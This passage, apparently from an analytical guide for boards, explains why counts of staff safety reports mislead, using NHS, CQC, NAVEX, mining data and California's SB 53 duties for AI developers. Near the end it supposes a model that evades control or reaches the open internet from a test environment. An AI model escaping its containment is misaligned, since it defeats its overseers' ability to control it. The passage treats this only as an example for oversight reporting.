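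The denominator also has to reflect exposure, meaning the opportunities for something reportable to happen. Suppose a company with 400 staff and 12 reports a year hires 200 salespeople who don't work near hazards. Its rate falls from 3 reports per 100 employees to 2, although the people doing the dangerous work face the same hazards and report them just as often.

Layoffs can hide a drop in reporting from a board that looks only at reports per head. Suppose the same company cuts its staff from 400 to 300 without reducing the work, and reports fall from 12 to 9. The rate stays at 3 per 100 staff. But if hazards depend on the amount of work, there are as many as before, and staff now report a quarter fewer of them.

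### Reports per 100 employees

Companies usually divide hotline reports by headcount. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports from 4,052 organizations with about 77 million employees. The median organization received 1.65 reports per 100 employees in 2025. Dividing all the reports by all the employees gives about 3.1 per 100, nearly twice the median, so a director needs to know which kind of average a benchmark uses.

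The middle half of organizations received between 0.71 and 4.36 reports per 100 employees, and the middle 80% received between 0.3 and 13.6. Even after adjusting for headcount, an organization at the top of the wider range receives about 45 times as many reports as one at the bottom.

Some of this spread comes from what organizations count. Those that log reports from every source, including emails and conversations with managers, had a median of 2.36 reports per 100 employees. Those that track only web forms and the hotline had a median of 1.06. A company with 1.5 reports per 100 employees would therefore be below the median in the first group but above it in the second.

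NAVEX also leaves out organizations that received fewer than 10 reports in the year. To be included, a company with 400 employees needs at least 2.5 reports per 100 employees, while one with 50,000 needs only 0.02. The median for organizations with fewer than 2,500 employees was 3.27 reports per 100, and no larger size group had a median above 1.4. At least some of that gap must come from the cutoff, which removes small companies with few reports but hardly any large ones. The cutoff also removes every organization with no reports, as the Saudi study of sentinel events left out hospitals that had reported none.

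NAVEX itself shows in an appendix how such a rule can mislead. In its made-up example, nine values average 0.5. Most of them then fall, including three that drop to zero. If an analyst leaves out the zeros, the average rises to 0.55, although the average of all nine has fallen to about 0.37.

Health and safety also accounted for only 6.6% of the reports in the benchmark, so a board that compared its staff safety reports with the median of 1.65 would be using a figure based mostly on reports about other subjects.

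NAVEX advises organizations to look more closely if their rate is above or below the normal range. That is more sensible than treating only high or only low rates as bad, but if "normal" means the middle half, half of all organizations will always be outside it.

The subjects of the reports may be more informative than the rate. Organizations with very low reporting rates received an unusually large share of reports about accounting and an unusually small share about workplace conduct. NAVEX thinks this raises questions about how these organizations explain what their reporting systems are for. Bullying and rudeness probably occur in most large workplaces, so when a hotline receives few reports about them, it is more likely that employees think the hotline is only for certain kinds of problems than that they are unusually polite.

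### Reports per unit of activity

Activity is often closer to exposure than headcount is. NHS England uses bed days for hospitals, but community services mostly see people who aren't in a hospital bed, so for them it uses care contacts, such as a nurse's visit. For ambulance trusts it uses ambulance contacts. These are the ranges for January to March 2026:

| Type of trust | Incidents per | Lowest | Highest |
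|---|---|---|---|
| Acute | 1,000 bed days | 9 | 124 |
| Mental health | 1,000 bed days | 22 | 273 |
| Specialist | 1,000 bed days | 27 | 221 |
| Community | 1,000 care contacts | 0 | 14 |
| Ambulance | 100,000 ambulance contacts | 77 | 705 |

NHS England's text gives the ambulance rates per 1,000 contacts, but its chart is labelled per 100,000, and only the chart can be right. Ambulance trusts recorded 14,239 incidents that quarter. If the rates were 77 or more per 1,000 contacts, the trusts would have had at most about 185,000 contacts in three months, far too few for the whole of England.

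The previous quarter's ambulance rates had a different error. NHS England had left two of the three months out of the total for ambulance contacts, and corrected this in April 2026. If the three months were equally busy, the mistake tripled every ambulance trust's rate. A director who saw the original figures might have worried about a surge in incidents or welcomed greater openness, although only the denominator had changed.

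Bed days have a weakness as well, because they count only beds occupied overnight. Suppose two hospitals each have 10,000 bed days and 300 ward incidents, but one also has 300 incidents in its emergency department and outpatient clinics. That hospital's rate is 60 per 1,000 bed days and the other's is 30, even if their wards are equally safe and their staff report incidents equally readily. NHS England left Moorfields Eye Hospital out of the latest comparison "for readability purposes", although the hospital had submitted its bed days. Most eye patients go home the same day, so its rate per bed day was probably very high.

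Missing data can also change the range of rates. The highest rate among acute trusts fell from 202 in the last quarter of 2025 to 124 in the next quarter. Five trusts had no bed-day figures in the later quarter, so the trust with the highest rate may have been missing from the later data.

Even so, the range of 9 to 124 is much too wide to be due to chance. A hospital with about 550 occupied beds has 50,000 bed days in a quarter. At 9 incidents per 1,000 bed days it would record 450, and chance would rarely move that count by more than about 40. Differences in patients, services and definitions must explain part of the range, and differences in willingness to report probably explain much of the rest.

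Japanese hospitals show a similar spread. *Patient safety management systems and activities related to promoting voluntary in-hospital reporting* found that 603 hospitals received an average of 4.05 internal reports per bed each year, with a standard deviation of 3.52. Hospitals with at least 200 beds averaged 4.40 and smaller ones 3.61. Dividing by beds should have removed that difference if larger hospitals differed only in having more activity, in proportion to their beds. Larger hospitals may do riskier work or have more staff whose job is to encourage reporting. Fewer than one in five hospitals replied to the survey, so the averages may not represent the country.

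Dividing by headcount or activity cannot correct for a new recording system either. NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report (January 2021 to December 2024)* (2026) compares the old national system with its replacement. Incidents with a recorded level of harm averaged about 204,000 a month when the old system was dominant and 232,000 after every trust had switched, a rise of 13%. The rise was largest for the more serious incidents. NHS England thinks a real increase in harm is unlikely, and suggests that the figures rose because staff were unfamiliar with the new system and different kinds of organization were using it.

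Mergers are easier to handle. NHS England warns that its counts for individual trusts in that publication aren't adjusted for mergers, so a trust that took over a neighbor of the same size could seem to have twice as many incidents. Dividing by bed days would remove that jump, as long as the reports and the bed days cover the same sites.

### A growing company

Suppose an AI company has 400 staff and launches 20 models or updates in one year, then has 600 staff and 45 launches the next. Staff safety reports fall from 12 to 9. The last column gives the probability of a fall at least this large if the true rate in that row had not changed.

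| Measure | First year | Second year | Change | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 12 | 9 | −25% | 0.33 |
| Reports per 100 staff | 3.0 | 1.5 | −50% | 0.085 |
| Reports per launch | 0.6 | 0.2 | −67% | 0.011 |

The probabilities come from an exact test that takes the total of 21 reports as fixed and uses the binomial formula to calculate the probability of each possible split between the two years. The second year had 600 of the 1,000 staff-years. If the rate per head had stayed the same, each report would have had a 60% chance of coming in the second year. The company would then have expected 12.6 of the 21 reports that year, and the chance of 9 or fewer would have been 0.085. The second year also had 45 of the 65 launches, or 69%. If the rate per launch had stayed the same, the company would have expected about 14.5 reports that year, and the chance of 9 or fewer would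 have been 0.011.

These probabilities are one-sided because they count only falls. For a board that would have been equally interested in a rise, they roughly double, to 0.17 and 0.02. By the usual threshold of 0.05, chance is a reasonable explanation for the fall per head but not for the fall per launch.

The size of each fall is very uncertain. The 95% range for the true change runs from a fall of 81% to a rise of 29% for reports per head, and from a fall of 88% to a fall of 14% for reports per launch. A slide that shows "down 50%" without such a range makes 21 reports look much more informative than they are.

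Dividing by launches also assumes that reportable events increase in proportion to launches. They may not, since a launch can be anything from a minor update to a new model, and some reports have nothing to do with launches. If half of the first year's reports came from launches and half from everyday work that grows with headcount, the company should have expected 6 × 45/20 + 6 × 600/400 = 22.5 reports in the second year, and it received 60% fewer. Someone who wants a particular answer can choose a fall of 25%, 50%, 60% or 67%, so the board should settle on the denominator before it sees the figures.

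Even if the fall in reports is unlikely to be due to chance, the board still doesn't know what caused it. The company may have improved its testing, or most of the extra launches may have been harmless. Staff may have been too busy with 45 launches to write reports, or afraid of delaying a launch. The newcomers may also not know how to report. If the 400 original staff filed all 9 reports, their rate fell only from 3.0 to 2.25 per 100, and the board should find out what the other 200 learned in their induction.

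### Control limits and funnel plots

A board that compares departments will always find one with the lowest rate, even if all of them are equally safe and willing to report. Control limits help the board decide which differences deserve attention. They are lines on a chart, placed so that results would rarely fall outside them by chance alone.

*Funnel plots for comparing institutional performance* (2004), by statistician David Spiegelhalter, recommends plotting each institution's result against a measure of its precision, such as the number of patients. Chance affects the results of small institutions more, so the control limits start wide and narrow as precision increases, forming a funnel.

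The table shows 95% Poisson limits for departments that all have a true rate of 3 reports per 100 staff a year.

| Staff in department | Expected reports | Range of reports within the limits | Same range per 100 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 0–7 | 0–7.0 |
| 200 | 6 | 2–11 | 1.0–5.5 |
| 400 | 12 | 6–19 | 1.5–4.8 |
| 1,600 | 48 | 35–62 | 2.2–3.9 |

A department of 100 people that files no reports is still within the limits, because that would happen by chance in about 5% of years. A low-reporting alarm could therefore never go off there, even if fear stopped everyone from reporting. Zero reports fall below the lower limit only when a department would be expected to file at least 3.7 a year, which at this rate takes about 123 staff. Smaller departments would have to combine several years of data, and a manager whom staff feared may have left by then.

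The funnel's center can be uncertain too. If the growing company drew its funnel around the first year's rate of 3 per 100, it would expect 18 reports from 600 staff, with a lower limit of 10. The 9 reports it received would fall just below that limit. But the exact test gave a probability of 0.085, because the first year's count of 12 was also subject to chance. If the rate of 3 per 100 had come from five such years, with 60 reports from 2,000 staff-years, the same test would give 0.028.

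For large organizations, by contrast, the limits are too narrow. Suppose acute trusts average 40 incidents per 1,000 bed days. For a trust with 50,000 bed days, the 95% limits would be about 38 and 42. Actual rates range from 9 to 124, so most trusts would probably fall outside their limits, making the limits useless as an alarm.

Statisticians call this overdispersion, which means that results vary more than chance would predict, often because of unmeasured differences between institutions. The usual remedy is to widen the limits. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* does this for 41 hospitals that treated acute coronary syndromes, such as heart attacks. The variance of their results was about 4.4 times what chance would predict, so the corrected limits were about 2.1 times as wide. Several hospitals were outliers before the correction. Afterwards,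 only two were, one worse than expected and one better.

A related method allows for real differences between institutions that no adjustment can remove. With this method, the funnel stops narrowing as volume grows and its limits become nearly parallel, according to *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions*, a case study for the REF, the British assessment of university research.

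Widening the limits to allow for unmeasured differences between hospitals makes sense for deaths, where those differences are mostly in how ill the patients were. It is riskier for staff reports, because the unmeasured differences include how willing staff are to report, which is what the board wants to find out. If many hospitals suppress reports, the suppression adds to the spread and so widens the limits, and more of the hospitals with few reports then count as normal.

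### Expected reports at English hospitals

An observed-to-expected ratio, which compares an organization with its peers, has the same limitation as a rate because it is the product of two other ratios:

observed ÷ expected = (own hazard rate ÷ peers' hazard rate) × (own propensity ÷ peers' propensity)

In 2013 the Care Quality Commission (CQC) began using comparisons like this to look for hospitals where staff might be reporting too little. These comparisons were part of Intelligent Monitoring, a tool that combined many indicators to help the regulator decide where to inspect. For each indicator, a trust received 0 points for no evidence of risk, 1 for a risk and 2 for an elevated risk.

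CQC's *Intelligent Monitoring Report* (2013) on West Hertfordshire Hospitals NHS Trust has two indicators of under-reporting:

| Potential under-reporting of | Observed | Expected | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient safety incidents | 226.85 | 235.27 | 0.96 | No evidence of risk |
| Incidents with death or severe harm | 2.11 | 1.49 | 1.42 | No evidence of risk |

(A separate indicator looked at the share of reported incidents that were harmful.) The figures are not whole numbers, so they are presumably rates or adjusted counts. In any case, a 4% shortfall is small. Even if 235 were a plain count, chance alone would typically move it by about 15.

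The first ratio suggests that the trust's reporting was ordinary. The trust may have had ordinary hazards and staff who reported an ordinary share of them. But a trust with 50% more hazards than its peers, whose staff were 64% as likely to report them, would also have a ratio of 0.96. If staff at every English hospital had reported only one incident in ten, the expected figure would have been as low as the observed one, so the comparison could not have revealed the underreporting.

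These indicators treated too few reports as the danger, whereas dashboards usually flag too many. But the same tool always flagged a trust when staff took concerns directly to CQC and CQC validated them. West Hertfordshire had an elevated risk for these whistleblowing alerts.

The two rules are compatible if staff go to a regulator mainly after their employer has ignored them. In that case, an outside alert is evidence that the internal system has failed, while an internal report is evidence that someone still trusts it. But outside alerts also depend on how willing staff are to make them. A trust gets no flag if its staff are too frightened to contact the regulator, but might get one if they know their legal rights.

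The whistleblowing rule also had no denominator. If every trust produced 0.2 validated alerts a year per 1,000 staff, a trust with 2,000 staff would have a 33% chance of at least one alert in a year, and a trust with 10,000 would have an 86% chance, even though their staff were equally worried. CQC later limited the indicator to current cases, which would shorten the time a trust spent under a flag but would not adjust for its size.

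A single flag could change a trust's risk band. West Hertfordshire scored 9 points out of a possible 172, or 5.2%, which put it in the third of six bands. Without the 2 points for whistleblowing, it would have scored 4.1% and dropped into the fourth band under CQC's thresholds. Later evaluators used the line between those two bands to separate high-risk from low-risk trusts.

### How well the tool predicted inspection results

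CQC was encouraged at first because, according to its chief inspector of hospitals, Mike Richards, the first 18 inspections showed that hospitals in the highest-risk band tended to provide poorer care. He added that there were exceptions, and that inspectors had been reassured about the quality of care at Nottingham University Hospitals, which the tool had placed in a higher-risk band.

The pattern largely disappeared with more data. Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Monitoring?*, matched trusts' risk scores with the results of 103 later inspections. They counted a trust as performing poorly if inspectors rated it "Requires improvement" or "Inadequate".

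| Risk band before inspection | Performing well | Performing poorly | Share performing poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk (bands 1–3) | 11 | 39 | 78% |
| Low risk (bands 4–6) | 10 | 43 | 81% |

Trusts that the tool rated low-risk were slightly more likely to perform poorly. The tool was right for 47.6% of trusts, whereas calling every trust poor would have been right for 80%.

The tool did a little better at finding the worst trusts. Of the 27 trusts in the highest-risk band, 6 (22%) turned out to be inadequate, compared with 7 of the other 76 (9%). This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and a regulator that inspected only the top band would have missed 7 of the 13 inadequate trusts. Griffiths and colleagues note that CQC may have used other information to choose which trusts to inspect early, which could have made the tool look better or worse than it was.

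One possible explanation is that the overall score gave every indicator the same weight, which obscured the useful ones. Allen, Walshe and colleagues (2019), in *Do performance indicators predict regulator ratings of healthcare providers?*, tested this by using a statistical model to set the weights. They had ratings for all 156 acute trusts and enough complete data to use 57 indicators for 120 of them. The model matched every overall rating in the half of the trusts that inspectors had visited first. On the other half, it was right only 24% of the time, about the same as guessing.

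A model built from 57 indicators and about 60 trusts can fit nearly any set of ratings by picking up accidental patterns that don't appear in other data. A board that tries to predict trouble in 20 departments from 15 indicators will have the same problem, and its model will appear to perform best on the data used to build it.

The thresholds also discarded information. Allen and colleagues found that 94% of safety indicator results were "no evidence of risk", yet inspectors rated most trusts as requiring improvement on safety. A trust just inside the threshold on every indicator would have shown no evidence of risk, while one that did very well on all but one indicator would have been flagged. A board would learn more from following West Hertfordshire's ratio of 0.96 from year to year than from the label "no evidence of risk".

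Neither evaluation settles whether low reporting is a warning sign. The two under-reporting indicators could contribute at most 4 of West Hertfordshire's 172 possible points, so the total score could have failed even if those indicators worked well. The inspectors' ratings may also have been unreliable, or have measured something different from the indicators. CQC later replaced the tool, according to *Using big data to detect failing hospitals*, an article from UKRI, the British public research funder.

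Another reason for the failure, according to UKRI, is that a single score for a trust can combine world-class stroke care with poor maternity care. Allen and colleagues recommend monitoring smaller units, such as specialties and wards, and looking at trends as well as snapshots. For staff reports, however, smaller units mean smaller counts. A ward expected to file only 3 reports a year would not cross a control limit if it filed none, so its silence would have to be detected another way, such as through a visit or a confidential survey.

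## Grading reports by severity

A total counts a report of a patient's death the same as a report of a late dose that did no harm. Grading reports by severity separates the two, and it may also help with the inversion problem. If serious events are harder to hide than minor ones, fear should mainly reduce the number of minor reports. A higher ratio of minor to serious reports would then suggest that staff are more open about small problems.

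Suppose three organizations each have 1,000 harmless events a year, and their staff report every harmful event. The first two have 20 harmful events each, and the third has 120.

| Organization | Share of harmless events reported | Harmless reports | Harmful reports | Total | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 60% | 600 | 20 | 620 | 3% |
| Silent about small problems | 10% | 100 | 20 | 120 | 17% |
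| Open, with more harm | 60% | 600 | 120 | 720 | 17% |

By the total, the second organization looks much safer than the first, although both have the same amount of harm. The harmful share, which is the percentage of reports that describe harm, would make a board look at the second organization more closely. But the third has the same share because six times as many people were hurt. The ratio behind the share has two parts:

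harmful reports ÷ harmless reports = (harmful events ÷ harmless events) × (propensity for harmful events ÷ propensity for harmless events)

The amount of activity cancels out of the harmful share, so the share can be calculated without bed days or headcount. But suppression that affects all grades equally cancels out too. If staff in the second organization also reported only a tenth of harmful events, it would have 102 reports, 2 of them harmful. Its harmful share would be about 2%, which would look better than the open organization's 3%.

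Separate rates for each grade keep more information than the share does, because a board can calculate the share from the rates but not the reverse. The rates show that the third organization has six times as many harmful reports as the second, and that the second has far fewer harmless reports than the first. Howell and colleagues also used separate rates to find a link between staffing and reports of harm. The weakness of separate rates is that they divide small counts into even smaller ones.

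### Harm grades in England

NHS England gives the highest level of physical harm for 739,846 incidents that staff and others recorded from January to March 2026:

| Physical harm | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 473,479 | 64% |
| Low | 223,409 | 30.2% |
| Moderate | 35,221 | 4.76% |
| Severe | 3,611 | 0.49% |
| Fatal | 4,126 | 0.56% |

About 36% of the incidents caused some harm, and about 1% were severe or fatal. A department that filed 12 reports a year with this mix would report a severe or fatal incident about once every eight years, so its rate of such incidents would be useless as a warning of rising risk.

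Deaths outnumber cases of severe harm partly because of how the NHS defines the grades. Under NHS England's *Policy guidance on recording patient safety events and levels of harm*, staff choose "fatal" if the patient has died and the incident may have contributed. Mental health services also record every apparent suicide by a current patient.

The table leaves out another 64,223 incidents, which NHS England presumes involved no patient. Counting them as harmless would lower the harmful share from 36% to 33%, so two hospitals' shares are comparable only if both treat such incidents the same way.

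In 2013 CQC used the share of reported incidents that were harmful as one of its risk indicators. At West Hertfordshire the share was 13%, compared with an expected 28%, and CQC found no evidence of risk on this measure. It presumably treated only a high share as a warning. A low share could mean that staff reported many small problems or that few patients were hurt, but also that staff left harm unreported or graded it too low. CQC rated the same trust as an elevated risk for its hospital mortality ratio and for deaths in trauma and orthopedics. Mortality ratios are weak evidence of preventable harm, but these results are a reason not to find the low share reassuring.

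### Whether staff report serious events more readily

Some serious events are hard to leave out of the records. Reporting certain deaths and some other incidents to the CQC became mandatory in April 2010 (NHS England, 2021).

By contrast, Sari and colleagues reviewed patient records at an English hospital and found that staff had reported only 4% of harmful incidents but 26% of harmless ones. If staff had reported harmful incidents as readily as harmless ones, harmful reports would have risen from 6 to about 35, and their share of all reports from 11% to 42%, which matches the harmful share of all the incidents the researchers found. A board that treated a high harmful share as a warning would have been alarmed by this improvement in reporting.

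Serious harm can be harder to notice than minor harm. A fatal infection can look like the course of the patient's illness, while everyone on a ward may notice a fall that leaves only a bruise. The mix of severity grades is therefore better evidence about whether reports are being suppressed if the serious category contains only events that staff can hardly overlook or explain away.

A high share can mislead a board about individual departments too. *The harm susceptibility model* (Pham, Colantuoni and colleagues, 2010) used reports from 20 NHS trusts to rank work areas by a ratio measuring how prone their incidents were to cause harm. In one trust the ratio ranged from 0.25 to 4.30, with the pharmacy highest. The paper proposes the ratio as a way to find areas with weak defenses against errors. But if pharmacists correct wrong doses without reporting them, only the errors they miss will appear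 in the reports, and the pharmacy will have a high ratio even if its defenses are good. Differences between trusts accounted for 55% of the variation in harm, so the paper recommends comparing areas only within a trust.

### How consistently staff grade harm

All of these measures depend on staff grading similar events alike. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2020), in *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses*, asked 287 nurses at two Korean hospitals to grade nine written scenarios on a seven-point scale, from circumstances that could cause an error to an event that may have contributed to a death. Nearly all had received patient safety training, but their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.21.

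The nurses disagreed much more about how bad the harm was than about whether there was any. The table groups their published answers for five of the scenarios.

| Scenario | Nurses who saw at least mild harm | Nurses who saw severe harm or worse |
|---|---|---|
| Cut to a body part during surgery | Over 99% | 71% |
| Mislabeled specimen | 98% | 59% |
| Allergic reaction to contrast dye | 95% | 44% |
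| Problem with a chest drain | 74% | 3% |
| Medication at the wrong time | 46% | 2% |

The harmful share would therefore be fairly stable for the first three scenarios, but the number of severe reports would depend heavily on who filled in the form. By contrast, hardly anyone thought late or early medication was severe, but the nurses split almost evenly on whether it was harmful. These errors are common, so a hospital's harmful share could change by several percentage points just because its staff started to grade them differently.

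Experience seems to help graders agree, but not enough. Lee and colleagues cite a kappa of 0.45 from *The reliability of AHRQ Common Format Harm Scales* (2015), which surveyed American quality, risk and safety managers. Changing the scale doesn't resolve the disagreement either. In *Development and interrater agreement of a novel classification*, four doctors graded 174 cases on three scales, and kappa ranged from 0.33 to 0.47.

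When harm is rare, reviewers can agree on most cases even if their judgments are unreliable. In *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, pairs of family doctors agreed on whether there was avoidable harm in 92.9% of 3,447 cases, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.12. Two reviewers who each picked 4% of the cases at random would agree on about 92%, because both would leave most cases unmarked. If each doctor found avoidable harm in about 4% of cases, the other would have agreed on only about one in six of those. The doctors also had to judge whether the harm was avoidable, which is harder than grading its severity.

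Random disagreement about severity partly averages out over thousands of reports, but a consistent difference between groups does not. In *Getting the whole story*, van Dael, Gillespie and colleagues (2021) found 446 events at a large London hospital that appeared in both a staff report and a patient's complaint. The complaint described more harm than the staff report in 60% of them. Patients described 78 events as causing long-term harm or death, and staff had graded 69% of these as low harm, no harm or a near miss. When staff graded an event as causing long-term harm or death, patients always agreed.

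People who complain are probably not typical patients, and some may blame an incident for harm that their illness caused. Staff also usually write their reports soon after the event, before the full harm is clear. Even so, a board that sees only the staff's first grades may greatly underestimate how much serious harm patients experienced.

### Pressure to downgrade

A higher grade often creates more work and scrutiny. In England, a grade of moderate or above triggers the duty of candour, which requires the hospital to tell the patient what went wrong. A manager who wants to avoid that conversation has a reason to choose a lower grade, and the line between low and moderate harm can be fine. If a patient needs one extra clinic visit, the harm may still be low, but a second visit makes it moderate.

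NHS England lets both the person who filed a report and the designated users who review it change its severity grade later. National reviewers can flag grades that look wrong but do not alter them. Changing a grade can be justified, because an injury may turn out to be worse than it seemed or a death may turn out to have natural causes. But managers can also change grades to play down serious incidents, as an emergency doctor said happened at Stafford.

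Even a little downgrading can distort the rates for the higher grades. If a tenth of the incidents graded as low harm in early 2026 had been moderate, the true number of moderate incidents would have been 63% higher than the published number. The harmful share would still have been 36%, because both grades count as harm. That share is more vulnerable to managers changing low harm to no harm.

NHS England asks for a written explanation of every grade change. A board could have someone outside the department read a sample of these explanations and regrade the incidents without seeing the original grades. If managers' changes nearly always lower the grade, that would be worth investigating even if the total number of reports looked normal.

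### Severity indexes

A severity index weights each report by its grade and adds up the weights, so the board has only one number to follow. If a harmful report counts as much as 30 harmless ones, the three organizations in the first example score 1,200, 700 and 4,200. The third organization now ranks as the most dangerous, but the silent one still looks safer than the open one, although both have the same amount of harm.

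A larger weight reduces this problem. With a weight of 300, the scores are 6,600, 6,100 and 36,600, and the first two are nearly equal. But at that weight the index is little more than 300 times the number of harmful reports, a count the board could have read directly.

With ordinary weights, trivial reports can outweigh grave ones. The English data contain 115 harmless incidents for every fatal one. If a death counted as 100 harmless incidents, the 4,126 deaths would still contribute less to the index than the harmless incidents. A campaign that doubled harmless reports would then raise the index more than a doubling of deaths would.

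Workplaces can avoid choosing weights by counting the days that injured workers miss. *Development of a Conceptual Framework for Occupational Safety and Health* lists two versions of this measure, days lost per recorded incident and days lost per million hours worked. Suppose a factory has ten injuries that each keep a worker home for one day and one that keeps a worker home for 60 days, an average of 6.4 days per injury. If eight of the one-day injuries go unrecorded, the average rises to 20.7 days, while days lost per million hours fall by only 11%. Days lost per incident, like the harmful share, therefore rises when minor injuries go unreported. Days lost per million hours is much less sensitive to whether workers report minor injuries, but it depends heavily on how long a few people stay home.

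### Heinrich's triangle

In the 1930s Herbert Heinrich, an early writer on industrial safety, proposed that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 near misses. People usually draw the ratio as a triangle with the major injury at the top. If the ratio were the same everywhere, a board could use it to measure how many near misses go unreported. A factory with two major injuries and 60 near-miss reports would have had 600 near misses, so its staff would have reported one in ten.

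A fixed ratio would also make research much easier. Serious harm from medication errors is so rare that detecting a change in it takes a lot of time and money. *Can the Heinrich ratio be used to predict harm from medication errors?* therefore examined whether researchers could count harmless errors instead and extrapolate.

The evidence is against a fixed ratio of minor to major outcomes. *Is the Principle of a Stable Heinrich Ratio a Myth?* (2008) found that the proportions varied widely across studies of medication errors and data on emergency department visits. In British road accident data, the proportions also changed systematically. In American construction, Mendeloff and Burns found that states with low recorded injury rates tended to have high death rates. Heinrich's original data are no longer available, so nobody can check how he arrived at his figures.

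A weaker version of the idea is that workplaces with more minor events are more likely to have a fatal one later. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, tested this with data from 27,446 American mines between 2000 and 2012. They compared each mine's events in one year with whether anyone died there the next year. The last column gives the factor by which one more event multiplied the odds of a death the next year, after adjusting for hours worked and the other kinds of event.

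| Event | Number reported | Change in odds of a death the next year |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 1,613 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 99,643 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 47,643 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event without injury | 22,140 | 1.02 |

These numbers do not form a triangle, because there were far fewer events without injury than injuries that led to lost working days. When Yorio and Moore grouped mines by days lost instead, the pattern was closer to Heinrich's. Mines with more than 100 lost or restricted days in a year had 2.7 times the odds of a death in the next year as mines with none, after adjustment for hours worked. They conclude that reducing minor events should reduce deaths, but by an unknown proportion. This conclusion infers causation from a correlation, and mines may not have reported every event.

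The study also shows how uncertain the weights in a severity index would be. Before adjustment, each disabling injury multiplied the odds of a death by 6.63, and each event without injury multiplied them by 1.08. Because odds ratios multiply, 25 events without injury are enough to match one disabling injury (1.08 to the power of 25 is about 6.8), not the roughly 83 that Yorio and Moore calculate. With the adjusted figures, 16 are enough.

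### Grading what could have happened

About three-quarters of the mines' events without injury were rock falls from a roof or working face, which could easily have killed someone standing underneath. This may be why these events predicted deaths when most injuries did not, although the estimates are too close to confirm a difference. A scale based on actual harm would put all these rock falls in the lowest grade.

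NHS England tells staff to grade only the actual effect on the patient and not to speculate about worse outcomes. A nurse who stops a colleague from giving a fatal dose would therefore record no harm, the same grade as a harmless dose given an hour late. This keeps the grades closer to observable facts but hides the near misses that a board would most want to know about.

Concerns fit such a scale even less well, because nothing has happened yet. A nurse who warns about thin night staffing, or an engineer who warns about a rushed release, has not described an injury. If the board counts these concerns as harmless reports, each one lowers the share of reports that involve harm and makes the organization look slightly safer. To rank concerns, the board needs to grade their potential severity, meaning how bad the outcome could be.

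Some existing schemes for near misses don't measure severity. Lee and colleagues used a scale with two grades for near misses, one for circumstances that could cause an error and one for an error that did not reach the patient. These grades describe how far the event got, so a fatal dose and a trivial one get the same grade if someone catches them at the same point.

US mine regulators instead use a fixed list of events that mines must report even if nobody is hurt, including unplanned roof falls, explosions, fires that burn for more than 30 minutes and failures of hoisting equipment. A list leaves less room for argument about what might have happened, and a manager can't downgrade an explosion because nobody was nearby. But it covers only dangers that someone thought of in advance, and many concerns are about new ones.

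*Validity and reliability of a method to estimate the potential harm* tests a way to grade both the likelihood and the degree of harm from medication errors. A remote chance of a death and a near-certain bruise need different responses. Multiplying the two grades into one score would bring back the problem with severity indexes. If a death counts as 100 harmless incidents, a concern about a 1% chance of a death would score the same as one harmless incident. A board would do better to see the grades separately, so that a combined score doesn't hide a small chance of a disaster.

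People will probably disagree even more about what could happen than about what did. When an incident involves no patient, NHS England asks whether it creates a risk of severe harm or death within two weeks. It accepts that the answers are subjective and speculative, and uses them to decide which incidents its national reviewers should look at. Potential severity is better suited to choosing incidents for review than to charting trends, because one person's overestimate takes only a little of the reviewers' time.

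## Staff safety reports inside AI companies

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to share some staff safety reports with their directors. This duty applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The full text is in AGORA's archive of AI laws, under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

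Such a company must let certain employees report anonymously if they believe in good faith that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the act's transparency rules. Every month, it must tell the person who reported how the investigation is going and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the disclosures and its responses with officers and directors, so sending the board only a count would hardly comply.

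The duty is narrow. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Employees can report if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* argues that all employees can most likely use the channel to report violations of the law, although the subsection that creates the channel mentions only this smaller group.

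If an engineer reported that a model had reached the open internet from a test environment, the report would count as a disclosure under SB 53 only if the engineer thought it revealed a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. A company whose staff file many safety reports could therefore have no legally required disclosures for years, and directors would learn very little from that count.

If a report alleges wrongdoing by an officer or director, the company doesn't have to share it with that person, so two directors could have different totals for the same quarter. An accused director who saw the full total on a board page would know that a report was missing from their copy, so the company may need to prepare separate versions of the page.

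The public will see much less. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an anonymized, aggregated summary each year of the reports from covered employees it has reviewed. Developers must separately report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. Most of these incidents involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, so the reports won't provide a count of ordinary near misses.

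### What the companies' channels count

OpenAI's internal channels cover much more than SB 53 requires. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (OpenAI, 2026), published in January, lets employees, interns and others who work for the company raise any good-faith concern that its technology could harm customers, third parties or society. Anyone who doesn't want to use normal channels can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, which Compliance manages and which accepts anonymous reports.

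Compliance reviews a safety concern with subject experts. It may conclude that the right people have already considered the decision, or it may refer the concern to senior leaders, the company's Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. For reports of misconduct, the policy commits the company to an update within 30 days in most cases. It sets no deadline for AI safety concerns, although SB 53 would require monthly updates on some of them.

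The policy also affects what a count would mean, because it encourages staff to try ordinary discussion first. They are to escalate concerns that discussion isn't addressing. This is sensible, since a colleague who knows the system may be able to answer a question in five minutes. But it adds another unknown:

expected formal reports = concerns × share that discussion does not settle × probability of then using the channel

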